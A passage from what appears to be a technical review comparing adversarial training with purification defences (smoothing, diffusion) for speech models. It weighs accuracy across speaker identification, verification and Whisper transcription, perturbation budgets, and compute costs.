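Much of the conflict between the Johns Hopkins and Whisper results comes from the difference in task. Processing can remove a lot of detail from a recording and still leave enough to pick one speaker out of 40. A transcript needs every word, so a defence that damages the speech makes the transcript less accurate. Verification is demanding in another way, as the smoothing results show.

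The gap also depends on the perturbation budget. In speaker identification under PGD, the best adversarially trained network at each budget was behind smoothing by 7.5 points at 0.001 and by 58 points at 0.01. A developer who expects only quiet perturbations could reasonably choose adversarial training, but these results rule it out for louder ones.

Adversarial training and purification also differ in when they require computation. Adversarial training requires extra computation once, about ten hours for Whisper-Medium in the experiments of Nafez and colleagues, and adds none when the model is in use. A purifier has to run on every recording. Bai and colleagues measured a processing time of 0.050 seconds per second of speech for diffusion and verification together, compared with 0.006 for random noise and verification. At that rate, ten hours of computation would purify roughly 230 hours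 of speech, although the two studies used different graphics cards. A busy transcription service would quickly exceed that total. A company with dozens of models and little traffic might prefer one purifier to dozens of adversarial training runs, if it can accept the loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.
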